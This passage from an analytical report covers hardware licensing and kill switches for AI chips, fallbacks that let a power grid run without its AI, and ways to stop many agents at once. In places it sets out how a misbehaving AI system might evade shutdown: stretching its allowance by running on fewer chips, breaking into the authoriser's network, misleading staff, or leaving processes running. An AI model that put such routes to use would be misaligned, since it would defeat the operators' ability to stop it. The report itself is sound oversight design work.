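Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across each chip. Every block works independently and follows the same steps:

1. The block generates a random number, known as a nonce, that it will use only once.
2. The chip sends the nonce to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. The authoriser might be a national regulator or a group of countries.
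3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature. If it is genuine, the block adds a set amount to a counter, its usage allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts a piece of logic that the chip needs, such as a circuit that adds numbers or routes data.

The authoriser signs with a private key that it keeps away from the chip. The block holds only the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one, so a thief who takes the chip apart finds no secret to copy. The manufacturer would build the public key into the circuit, where software can't change it. The nonce stops anyone from reusing a licence, because an old licence doesn't match the new number. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches an old licence at about 1 in 10²⁵.

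The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a stolen chip that loses power in transit needs a new licence before it can do useful work.

Most of each block is circuitry for checking signatures, which takes roughly 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need at most 400 million. They would take up about 0.5 per cent of a chip the size of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors. The space is a minor problem compared with the engineering. Petrie expects the blocks to complicate the chip's physical layout, and a flaw in them could stop legitimate work.

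### The odds for someone tampering with the chip

An attacker with physical access might use a voltage or laser pulse to make a circuit skip its check, or a focused ion beam to rewire it. If one circuit guards the whole chip, the attacker only has to defeat that circuit. If thousands of blocks each guard part of it, the attacker has to defeat almost all of them without damaging the logic they control, because one broken adder can spoil the whole computation. Petrie proposes placing the security transistors right beside the working ones to make each edit riskier. He also notes that the features on advanced chips are too small for the most common ion-beam tools.

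Adding blocks to a chip can make it much harder to unlock, because an attacker has to defeat every block without damage. Suppose, using invented success rates, that an attacker can defeat each block 99 times in 100. Against 1,000 blocks, the attack works with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about once in 23,000 attempts. A more skilled attacker who succeeds 999 times in 1,000 would unlock 37 per cent of chips with 1,000 blocks, but only about one in 22,000 with 10,000 blocks.

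The calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently, but as with a pair of cut-offs, a common cause could make them fail together. For example, a design mistake in the signature check would be present in every block. Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use different signature methods, including ones meant to resist quantum computers. Others would replace the random number with a permanent counter, or do without cryptography and compare the licence with secret data that the authoriser also holds. He also proposes that auditors check that no computation can bypass the blocks, and take apart a sample of finished chips to look for signs of sabotage during manufacture.

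### Licences in firmware

Petrie's blocks are an elaborate form of offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides offline licensing into three parts: a licence that permits a certain amount of work, a meter that measures how much the chip has done, and a throttling action that stops or slows the chip when the licence runs out. The meter might count calculations, energy, data transfers or clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a chip's work). In an earlier design, Petrie preferred clock cycles because they are relatively easy to track and hard to tamper with.

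That earlier design puts the licence check in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. Each licence carries the provider's signature, the fixed identity number of one chip and a serial number. The chip rejects a licence that has a false signature, names another chip or has an old serial number. O'Gara and colleagues note that the design depends on secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. Someone who tampers with the meter or the throttling action could still run the chip beyond its licence.

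*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American research institute, proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required an operating licence, that licence was current. CNAS suggests introducing this in stages. Firmware updates could add an early version to chips for export. The next chips would show lasting evidence of tampering, which might be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations could resist tampering.

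*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares Petrie's blocks with two other ways of metering a chip. One puts a separate "guarantee processor" between the chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The other adapts the performance counters that chips already have. The table adds firmware licensing to the comparison.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
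|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence | Quickest to introduce, because it uses security hardware already on the chip | A physical attack on one point may defeat it |
| Existing performance counters | Lowest cost | Engineers designed them for debugging, and firmware can reach them |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Easier to protect physically | Single point of failure, and it may slow the chip's communication |
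| Thousands of security blocks | An attacker must defeat nearly all of them | Needs new chips, and no single enclosure protects the blocks |

Firmware may be good enough for chips owned by a cooperative cloud company, which has little reason to attack them, but it is a weaker choice for chips that a hostile owner can take to a laboratory.

### How long a licence should last

A chip receives nothing if the authoriser refuses to renew its licence or if the network fails, so it has to respond the same way in both cases. If the licence lasts long enough to keep a hospital's computers running through a network outage, it will also keep a misbehaving AI system running for just as long after a refusal.

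Suppose a chip starts with permission to run for seven days and gets one more day's permission every day. It always has between six and seven days left, so it can keep running through a six-day network failure. But if the authoriser decides to stop it just after a renewal, it can run for another seven days. If the chip instead has one hour's permission, topped up every ten minutes, it can run for at most another hour, but a network failure of just over 50 minutes can stop it.

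| Allowance | Topped up | Network failure it always survives | Longest run after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Daily | 6 days | 7 days |
| 24 hours | Hourly | 23 hours | 24 hours |
| 1 hour | Every 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 1 hour |

More frequent renewals narrow the gap between the last two columns but can't reverse it. They also increase the authoriser's work, because in Petrie's design every block needs its own licence. A site with 100,000 chips and 1,000 blocks on each would need 100 million licences at every renewal. That is about 1,200 a second if renewals are daily and 167,000 if they are every ten minutes.

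Two details of Petrie's design make these figures less reliable. A chip loses its allowance when the power goes off, so if it restarts during a network failure, it cannot resume work until the network returns. A storm that cuts both electricity and communications could therefore stop a site that had six days of allowance left. The blocks also count operations rather than days, so an idle chip uses none of its allowance. An AI system that expected renewal to be refused could run on a tenth of its chips at a time and stretch seven days' allowance to ten weeks, if it could do its work that slowly. Metering time would close this loophole, but the chip would need a clock that nobody could tamper with.

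Petrie favours licences that last for days, so that people have time to restore communication. They could also send nonces and licences by satellite or carry them on storage devices. Long licences suit his main purpose, since a thief who wants to use chips for years gains little from a final week, but a week is much too long if an AI agent is making fraudulent payments. In OpenAI's Control Room, which is software, stored permissions expire in under a minute, so even a short outage could interrupt legitimate work. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how large a licence should be. For chips in a known data centre, the operator could use long licences as a backstop and rely on a faster cut-off, such as the power supply, for urgent stops.

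### Control of the keys

Anyone who steals the authoriser's private key can sign unlimited licences, and no number of blocks on the chip can prevent this. Destroying every copy of the key permanently disables the chips that depend on it. Petrie recommends storing keys in specialised secure hardware, keeping encrypted backups in several places and using a different key for each batch of chips, so that one theft exposes only one batch. The backups protect against loss, but each is another copy that could be stolen.

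The rightful holder of the key would also have great power, because it could shut down a competitor's or another country's data centres by declining to sign. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling political rather than technical, because many states would not accept one authority having this leverage over them.

To guard against key theft, Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several independent parties, which also spreads power over the chips. If five parties each hold one key, the number of signatures a chip requires determines both how many keys a thief needs and how many holders must refuse to sign to stop the chip.

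| Signatures required | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals needed to stop the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five signatures makes forgery hardest but gives every holder a veto over the chip's use. Requiring only one removes the veto but lets a single careless or corrupt holder keep a dangerous system running. Requiring three is a compromise, although two holders who correctly see a danger can't stop the chip without a third. Failing to answer has the same effect as refusing, so three offices that close for a holiday could shut down the chips by accident. Ansari notes that proposals for shared control of training runs leave unresolved what happens when a signatory doesn't respond. He rates such control as speculative and reports that no prototype exists.

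### Refusals that stop too much

A mistaken or malicious refusal to renew a licence could stop vital services along with the AI system it was aimed at, because a licence applies to the chip, whatever program is running on it. If a fraudulent agent and a hospital's scan-reading software share a group of chips, refusing the licence stops both. With short licences, an attacker can also stop the hospital's software by blocking renewals for just an hour.

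Ansari describes a licensing scheme from RAND that slows an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance instead of halting it. A hospital might be able to handle its most urgent scans at that speed. But 100,000 chips at 1 per cent could in principle do as much work as 1,000 at full speed, which may be enough for a harmful agent.

Ma and Forzani propose hardware that would let an authority choose how much to slow a chip. It restricts the L2 cache, a fast memory that the whole chip shares. In simulations of Nvidia's A100 chip, cutting this memory to an eighth of its capacity reduced the speed at which a language model processed a prompt by up to 80 per cent, but barely affected how fast it wrote an answer. Making the memory take eight times as long to respond reduced the writing speed by 80 per cent. The control slows some kinds of work more than others, so it may spare other programs,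 but it would slow a hospital's language model as much as a criminal's. Ma and Forzani have tested it only in simulation.

Petrie suggests later versions could license particular model weights or approved tasks. An authoriser could then refuse the agent and keep the scan reader running. But the blocks would have to identify what the chip was computing, which is much harder than counting operations.

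### Stopping an AI system instead of a thief

Petrie designed the blocks chiefly to prevent the unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips. He wants them to withstand a secret project with about a billion dollars to spend, and treats defending against a government with physical access to the chips as a more ambitious goal. Ma and Forzani criticise hardware proposals of this kind for focusing on people who should not have the chips and neglecting the danger from a model running on chips its owner is entitled to use.

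The blocks would work in the same way against such a model. An AI system that can act only through software can't rewire a circuit, so in this respect it is less of a threat than a thief with a laboratory. But a thief has no valid licence, whereas a deployed AI system gets a new one at every renewal until somebody notices a problem. If the authoriser's computer renews licences automatically, the dead man's switch protects against theft but not against misbehaviour by the AI system.

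The system could also target people and computers outside the chip, for example by breaking into the authoriser's network to use the key or by persuading staff that a suspicious pattern was harmless. Requests probably pass through the owner, so a system that manages the owner's network could hide a change in how it was using the chips. The authoriser therefore needs evidence that the system can't edit.

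A licence requirement on new chips also does not stop a copy of the weights that runs on older, unprotected ones. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequately secure chips. Ansari, citing Onni Aarne and colleagues, adds another four years for the chips to become sufficiently widespread. The total is five and a half to eight years from the start of serious work, and unprotected chips would remain in use after that. In a data centre that had only protected chips, the mechanism could still shut a system down without its cooperation, but only once the allowance ran out.

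### What existed by late 2026

Companies already sell chips with some of the necessary parts. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain functions of a processor, and Nvidia's H100 checks that its firmware carries a valid signature before it starts. These products show that a chip can enforce a licence in ordinary commerce, but CNAS says commercial versions generally lack protection against experts with physical access. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, published in September 2026, still described the CNAS licence as a proposal.

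In April 2026 Ansari rated embedded off-switches as needing research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include offline licensing in a plan for pausing large training runs worldwide. They acknowledge that some of their mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready to deploy.

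Methods for locating chips are further along. A server at a known place sends a chip a challenge, the chip sends back a signed reply, and the time this takes limits how far away the chip can be. Researchers have demonstrated this on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The method can reveal that a chip has left the country where it should be, but it doesn't stop the chip.

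American legislation has followed the same division. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to prevent AI chips from being smuggled to China. An early version would also have told the Commerce Department to assess whether chips needed a kill switch or a way to reduce their performance, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. By March 2026 the bill contained a clause to ensure that the required mechanisms would not affect how chips function, according to FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which urged Congress to support the bill.

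In June, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a more explicit version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). It specified that nothing in the section directed the government to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It also ruled out applying the requirements to chips in the United States.

The Semiconductor Industry Association objected even to the bill's tracking requirements, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him that the company could implement them. Nvidia, which belongs to the association, did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

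Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the package. If the final law keeps the limits in Huizenga's amendment, it will help officials find smuggled chips abroad without requiring any chip to have an off-switch.

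## Keeping infrastructure able to run without the AI

Refusing a licence or blocking a login can stop an AI system, but whoever gives the order is also responsible for everything else that stops. If nobody can run a power grid without its AI system, switching the system off may black out a city. The person in charge will then hesitate until the danger from the AI is almost certain, which may be too late.

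### How dependence raises the threshold for stopping

Let p be the probability that an AI system will cause serious harm if it keeps running, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of stopping it. If stopping prevents the whole loss, an operator who wants to keep average losses as low as possible should stop the AI when

p × L > C,

or, equivalently, when p is greater than C / L.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a company supplies a city with 500 megawatts of electricity. Its engineers suspect that the AI system on its grid may soon destroy several large transformers, which would cost $1 billion in repairs and lost supply. Nobody can run the grid without the AI, so stopping it would black out the city for the 20 hours that engineers need to investigate. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour of lost supply, the blackout would cost 500 × 20 × $10,000 = $100 million. The company should therefore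 stop the AI only if it thinks the disaster is more than 10 per cent likely.

Now suppose that dispatchers, the staff who direct the grid from a control room, can keep 95 per cent of the supply going without the AI. Stopping it then costs $5 million, and the threshold falls to 0.5 per cent. Few engineers would black out a city because of one unexplained command to a substation at night, but at this lower threshold such a command might be enough to justify stopping the AI.

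These savings depend on a fallback that starts when people need it and lasts until they finish investigating. In the table, C is the average cost of a stop.

| What happens when the AI stops | Cost of stopping | Stop if harm is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| The city has no power for 20 hours | $100 million | 10% |
| The fallback works for 8 hours, then fails | $62 million | 6.2% |
| The fallback lasts, but one time in ten it fails to start | $14.5 million | 1.45% |
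| The fallback always starts and lasts 20 hours | $5 million | 0.5% |

The threshold is higher if a stop comes too late to prevent all the damage. If half the loss would happen anyway, the threshold doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, or from 0.5 to 1 per cent with the fallback. It is also higher for a company that would bear the full cost of stopping but only part of the loss from the disaster. If the company would bear $200 million of the $1 billion, stopping saves it money only when the disaster is more than 50 per cent likely, or 2.5 per cent with the fallback. With the fallback, the company still has a reason to wait longer than the public would want, but the gap between their thresholds shrinks from 40 percentage points to two.

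A low threshold also means many false alarms. If the company stops the AI 200 times when the chance of disaster is 0.5 per cent, it prevents one disaster on average, and the 200 stops cost as much as the disaster would have. Under the rule, the company breaks even, but staff who have sat through dozens of needless stops may ignore the next warning.

*Can't we just unplug it?* suggests either avoiding reliance on increasingly capable but unproven systems or preparing to relieve the harm that a shutdown would cause. A company that wants to use AI on its grid has to prepare, and how much depends on what it lets the AI do.

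### Three levels of integration

A grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. The invented company gets 220 megawatts from a gas power station and 280 megawatts over a line from a neighbouring grid. That line can safely carry 300 megawatts. A battery can add 50 megawatts for up to two hours. Forty substations distribute the power, using switches called breakers to connect and disconnect lines. The AI runs in its supplier's data centre and reaches the grid only through a gateway, a computer that passes on permitted messages and blocks the rest.

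The protective relays must stay outside the AI's control, whatever its role. A relay measures the current in a line and opens a breaker within a fraction of a second if it detects a short circuit. It needs its own sensors and power supply, as a refinery's protection system does.

#### Advising dispatchers

An AI that only advises might recommend which line to take out of service for repairs. Dispatchers decide and enter the commands in the ordinary control software. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) call this human-in-the-loop operation, because nothing happens without a person's approval.

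An AI that only gives advice can still cause damage. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research, describes a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant draws on manuals, incident reports and supplier notices. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching operation that is unsafe but looks like normal procedure. A dispatcher handling too many alarms under time pressure may accept it.

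Dispatchers therefore need measurements that have not passed through the AI. They also need control software that works without it, a telephone or radio link to the power station, and enough practice to plan the next few hours themselves.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives the most detailed official advice on such arrangements. The American cybersecurity agency wrote this voluntary guidance with other US agencies and agencies in six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA prefers designs that send data out to the AI without giving it a lasting connection back into the control network. An AI that only gives advice needs no such connection, so the company can block all incoming traffic from it.

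#### Setting targets within limits

At a higher level of integration, the AI sends the power station and the battery new output targets every five minutes. Local controllers, which are simple on-site computers, follow these targets within limits the AI can't change. Dispatchers watch and can take over, an arrangement Sharma and Pursiainen call "human-on-the-loop". Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for the general practice of restricting an AI system's authority, its connections and the damage it can do.

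The gateway has to check the AI's targets together, using measurements the AI can't alter, because targets that are within each machine's limits can still be unsafe in combination. Suppose the power station accepts any target between 150 and 300 megawatts, and the battery can charge or discharge at up to 50. The AI could set the station to 150 and charge the battery at 50, both of which are allowed. The line would then have to bring in 400 megawatts, 100 more than it can safely carry. If the relays disconnected the line, the city would lose most of its power.

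The local controllers, their limits and the gateway's checks have to remain outside the AI. So does a conventional program that can calculate new targets, and staff have to know how to use it.

#### Operating equipment directly

An AI with direct control opens and closes breakers itself and adjusts the battery many times a second. People set the rules but take no part in individual actions. CISA advises operators to limit this kind of control unless a human is in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before anyone notices. It adds that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings.

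If the company goes ahead anyway, it needs more equipment that doesn't depend on the AI. The battery needs a controller that can run it by a fixed rule. Each substation needs a switch that locks out remote commands and breakers that staff can operate by hand. Dispatchers need a separate channel that reports which breakers are open and a radio system that keeps working if the main network fails.

### The handover, minute by minute

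CISA recommends deciding in advance when to return to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a set standard of safety or performance. The handover on the invented grid might then go like this.

| Time after the order | AI that advises | AI that sets targets | AI that operates equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First second | Nothing changes on the grid | The gateway rejects new targets, and controllers keep the last ones that passed its checks | The gateway blocks every command, and the battery follows its fixed rule |
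| Minute 1 | Dispatchers close the AI's screens and read the measurements directly | The battery adds 50 megawatts | Dispatchers halt all switching except by relays |
| Minutes 2 to 10 | They review the advice they recently accepted | The power station raises its output and factories cut their demand | The station and factories do the same, while dispatchers check every breaker's position over the separate channel |
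| Minutes 10 to 60 | They plan the next few hours with ordinary software | The conventional program proposes targets, and dispatchers approve them | Crews check the first ten substations and lock out remote commands |
| After the first hour | Normal supply continues | Supply continues at 95 per cent | Crews reach the last substation at about hour three |

An AI that only gives advice is easy to stop, but its earlier advice may still be in effect. If a dispatcher disconnected a power line an hour ago on a bad recommendation, the line will still be disconnected after the AI is shut down.

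If the AI has been setting the targets, dispatchers take over a grid running close to its limits. They can't adjust it as precisely, so they keep more in reserve, bringing in 225 megawatts over the line and 250 from the power station. Together these supply 475 megawatts, so factories that have agreed to help must use 25 less. The station can raise its output by 5 megawatts a minute, so it needs six minutes to add 30, and the factories need ten minutes to cut back. Until then the battery fills most of the gap, which takes at most 50 × 10/60, or about 8 megawatt-hours. Its controller must refuse any target that would leave less than about 10 megawatt-hours in the battery, so that the AI can't use up the energy needed for the handover.

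When an AI controls equipment by sending commands many times a second, people can't do the same by hand, so the handover has to begin automatically. A grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz in Europe, falls when demand exceeds supply. The controller of a 50-megawatt battery can measure this locally, without receiving any messages. If it adds 10 megawatts for every 0.1 hertz below 50, the battery reaches full power at 49.5 hertz. The controller has to be running before the AI stops, because the grid could fail while the controller starts up.

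Checking the substations takes the longest. Crews have to visit each one because the AI may have changed settings that the control room can't see. If each substation takes a crew 45 minutes, including travel, ten crews can visit all forty in three hours.

The company can return the AI to its old role in stages. Dispatchers could let it advise for a few weeks before it sets targets again. Sharma and Pursiainen similarly expect systems to switch between levels of oversight as conditions change. In a doubtful case, the company could also take away the AI's direct control but let it keep advising. That disrupts less than a full stop, but it is a poor choice if the engineers suspect the AI of misleading them.

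### Manual operation in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The attack did not involve AI, but staff had to restore power without the computers that normally ran the grid, as a company would have to if it could no longer trust an AI with direct control.

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, an information-sharing centre for the electricity industry, and SANS, a security training institute, reconstructs the attack. The attackers had apparently been in the companies' networks for more than six months. They used the companies' own control software to open breakers at at least 27 substations. They also locked dispatchers out of their workstations, wiped computers and overwrote the software in devices that carried commands to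 the substations, so even a dispatcher with a working computer could not have closed the breakers remotely. At at least one company, they had reprogrammed the backup power supply so that the company's own buildings would lose electricity too.

Staff went to the substations, switched them to manual operation and closed the breakers by hand. SANS reported that customers had power again within three to six hours. But the control systems took much longer to recover, and the companies were still operating under constraints when the US government reported on the attack two months later.

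The backup power failed because the attackers could reach it over the network, but the manual fallback worked because the breakers had hand controls and there were enough people to get to them. SANS warns that companies that rely more on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. Suppose the invented company has cut its ten crews to three because the AI seemed to make the others unnecessary. Visiting forty substations would now take fourteen rounds of 45 minutes, or ten and a half hours.

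E-ISAC and SANS rate the attack's effect on Ukraine's whole power system as low, so it doesn't show that people could restart a national grid by hand. Several of their recommendations would also help a company recover from an AI failure. They advise companies to have staff rehearse cutting off remote access and separating the control system from other networks. They also advise companies to keep trusted copies of software and settings in a vault, be able to rebuild their computers from scratch, and prepare to run parts of the grid as separate islands. Finally, they recommend letting each workstation control only part of the grid. Restricting an AI's accounts in the same way would keep one faulty system from opening every breaker in the city.

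### What can take over

Manual operation is the fallback that depends least on computers, but it is slow and needs many trained people. They will also be working in an emergency, and Sharma and Pursiainen note that stress and too much information impair human judgement. Dispatchers taking over a grid therefore need a short list of prepared actions more than they need full authority to decide what to do.

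Conventional software can do much of the work faster. A program that calculates targets from fixed rules will usually find a more expensive solution than the AI, but engineers can test it thoroughly and predict what it will do. Its main weakness is that people may neglect to update it. If the company builds a new substation and updates only the AI's map of the grid, the conventional program will calculate targets from an outdated map.

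An earlier or weaker AI model may keep more of the service running, especially in language work such as summarising fault reports. Switching to a weaker model is already an ordinary technique. Perez describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. But a model from the same developer may have the same flaw as the one it replaces. Using an earlier or weaker model suits emergencies where the new model's extra abilities are the danger, or where engineers have traced the fault to a recent update. Conventional software is safer if they don't know the cause.

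A company can also reduce the service until the remaining equipment and staff can handle it. On the invented grid, this means paying factories to use less power. In a worse emergency, dispatchers might disconnect whole districts in turn while keeping hospitals and water pumps supplied. They need to agree beforehand on the order in which districts lose power, because customers will object if dispatchers improvise it.

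These forms work best together. The battery's fixed rule covers the first seconds, conventional software covers the following hours, and crews can operate the breakers if the software fails too.

### Fallbacks that fail with the main system

A fallback doesn't help if the event that stops the AI also stops the fallback. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. The two were the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Mythos 5's users included infrastructure providers. Any customer that kept one as a backup for the other would have lost both on the same day.

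Different models can still fail together if they run in the same data centre, use the same cloud account or read the same data. In the scenario that Thapa and colleagues describe, switching to an older model would not help if it read the same corrupted manual as the assistant it replaced. They add that shared models, cloud providers and update channels can expose many otherwise independent organisations to the same failure. If neighbouring grids all lose the same AI on the same evening, the invented company may not get its 225 megawatts over the line, because its neighbour needs them.

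Sharing is expensive even when it doesn't always cause a failure. If half of the events that force the company to stop its AI also disable the fallback, stopping costs an average of 0.5 × $5 million + 0.5 × $100 million = $52.5 million. The stopping threshold rises from 0.5 to 5.25 per cent, and the company loses, on average, half of what the fallback would have saved it on each stop.

A device that looks conventional may also contain AI. CISA reports that some modern controllers run small trained models for tasks such as balancing loads and maintaining a safe state, and that some products with built-in AI may need an internet connection to function. It recommends asking suppliers where their products use AI, whether they can work without the supplier's cloud, and under what conditions the operator can turn the AI features off. If a device is meant to serve as a fallback, the company should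 also test the supplier's answers by disconnecting the device from the internet.

### Skill and spare capacity

CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Companies lose these skills as people forget them and as experienced staff leave. If 15 per cent of the invented company's dispatchers leave each year, only 44 per cent of those who ran the grid before the AI arrived will still be there after five years, and 20 per cent after ten. Their replacements may never have run it alone. A company that doesn't replace its retiring dispatchers will end up, more slowly, in a similar position to the Enterprise, which had only twenty crew members aboard when M-5 took over.

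Regular practice slows this loss. Dispatchers could plan one shift a week without the AI and compare their plan with its recommendations. CISA also suggests training staff to check an AI's outputs against other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses. Dispatchers who do this routinely will be better at noticing the AI's mistakes and at taking over from it.

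Spare capacity costs money even in years when nobody needs it. Suppose the extra dispatchers, crews and computers cost the company $4 million a year, and every two years it gets a warning of a 5 per cent chance of disaster. Without the fallback, that chance is below the 10 per cent threshold for stopping the AI, so the company keeps it running and accepts an average loss of $50 million. With the fallback, the company stops the AI at a cost of $5 million. The fallback therefore saves $45 million per warning, or $22.5 million a year, well above its cost. If such warnings came only once every 20 years, it would save $2.25 million a year and would not pay for itself on this basis alone.

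That calculation leaves out the value of having the same people and equipment during ordinary failures, such as when the AI crashes, a cable breaks or the supplier withdraws its model. It also leaves out how the benefit is shared. Companies may spend too little because the company pays the whole $4 million, while customers and insurers would receive much of the benefit.

### Drills with the AI disconnected

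A company can't know that its fallback works until it has run the grid with the AI disconnected. A drill that leaves the AI on and has dispatchers ignore it won't reveal what else relies on it. For instance, the software that sends out repair crews may use the same model. CISA recommends keeping an inventory of AI components and everything that depends on them, and disconnecting the AI is a good way to find what is missing from the inventory.

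The company can start in a simulator, then disconnect the AI from one district with ten substations, and later from the whole grid. A mild night is a sensible time for the first full drill, because if the city needs only 350 megawatts, dispatchers can supply it without asking factories to cut back. A night drill therefore doesn't test those cutbacks, so the company eventually has to run a daytime drill too.

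Some drills should last longer than a shift, because a fallback that needs four dispatchers instead of two may work well for six hours and then run out of rested people. Dispatchers should also practise without the telephone network or the usual measurements. A team that rehearses the same failure every year may be good at handling only that one, and E-ISAC and SANS recommend training for varied scenarios because attackers adapt.

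A drill on a live grid can cause a blackout, so the company should decide beforehand when it would end the drill early and reconnect the AI, for example if the flow on the line passes 290 megawatts. It should record how often drills end this way, because reconnecting the AI may not be possible in a real emergency. If drills mean that the fallback fails to start one time in 100 instead of one in ten, the average cost of stopping falls from $14.5 million to just under $6 million, and the threshold falls from 1.45 to about 0.6 per cent.

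### Tasks too fast for people

Keeping a grid independent of its AI has drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong. Dispatchers take time to approve actions, limits prevent some profitable ones, and the company has to hold energy in reserve. Sharma and Pursiainen also say that a human fallback is impossible for some tasks, such as balancing loads within milliseconds or preventing one electrical failure from setting off others. They accept full automation for these tasks if it works within preset safety constraints and has a fallback.

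That fallback can be a simpler machine. The relays and the battery's fixed rule both act faster than any dispatcher, and neither needs AI. Sharma and Pursiainen cite international technical guidance on the same approach, which covers non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. CISA also warns that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology, so much of today's AI would be a poor choice for the fastest work.

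The harder case is an AI that lets a grid do something no simpler controller can manage. Suppose the AI corrects disturbances within milliseconds, so the company's line can safely carry 380 megawatts instead of 300. If the AI stops, the battery can take 50 megawatts off the line at once, which leaves 330. The line may then fail before the power station can make up the difference. If the company caps the flow at 350 megawatts, the battery is enough, provided it holds a larger reserve to last until the station catches up.

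If power from the station costs $40 more per megawatt-hour than power from the line, giving up the last 30 megawatts costs the company an extra $1,200 an hour, or about $10.5 million a year if it would otherwise always use the full 380 megawatts. It could buy a larger battery instead. Either way, the company would be spending money to keep the grid in a condition that the fallback can handle.

Human control would not always work better than AI control. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI may fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training, and that people interpret unfamiliar situations better but reason less well under pressure. A company may reasonably leave the fastest tasks to an AI with a long record of doing them well. But if the company runs the line at 380 megawatts and only the AI can steady it, stopping the AI could black out the city within seconds, and the threshold for stopping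 it returns to 10 per cent.

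## Stopping many agents in time

A good fallback makes stopping an AI system less disruptive, but the stop still has to come before the harm. Stopping in time is harder when many agents work in different places. Suppose the company with the payment agent now uses 1,200 agents to pay bills for thousands of clients. The model runs in its developer's data centre, the agents' code runs on a cloud company's machines, and the agents hold logins at four banks. The agents also start other processes, such as a nightly job that resends failed payments.

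If one bank revokes the agents' logins, they can still pay through the other three. If the developer refuses their requests, they get no more output from the model, but the nightly job, which is ordinary code that doesn't need the model, keeps resending payments. Perez describes the general problem that many parties share control of an agent, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

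### Layers of interruption

People can stop agents at seven layers, and different parties control them.

| Layer | What a stop halts | Who controls it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | One call to the model | The company running the agent, or the model's developer | The agent, which can send another request |
| Session | One run of a task | The company running the agent, or the model's developer | The agent's other tasks |
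| Agent | All of one agent's tasks | The company running the agent | Other agents, and processes this one has already started |
| Credential | Use of one login or key | The service that accepts it, such as a bank | Anything that uses a different login |
| Customer account | Everything a customer runs with one provider | The model's developer or the cloud company | Whatever the customer runs with other providers |
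| Model | All use of one model | The developer, and any other company that hosts the model | Code that doesn't need the model, and copies that others hold |
| Data centre | Every machine on the site | The site's owner | Machines elsewhere, and instructions already sent |

MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. Axios reports that the switch then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company claims that the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. A customer would still have to check that the product covers every login its agents hold, including any that staff created in a hurry.

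The people who can see a problem may not be able to stop it. A bank sees the payments but not the instructions behind them, and the developer sees the model's output but may not know which payments went through. The finance director therefore needs a list, made in advance, of every provider, every login and every kind of process the agents may start. The list should also name someone at each provider who has authority to act. If each call takes five minutes, one person needs half an hour to call four banks, the cloud company and the developer, while six people calling at the same time need five minutes.

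Many harmful systems have no such arrangements. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept. Where someone could have stopped an agentic system but didn't, the missing element was mostly technical capacity rather than legal authority. Recorded incidents are not a random sample of AI failures, so the percentages may not hold more widely.

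### The timing condition

A stop comes in time if

detection + decision + execution + confirmation < time until serious harm,

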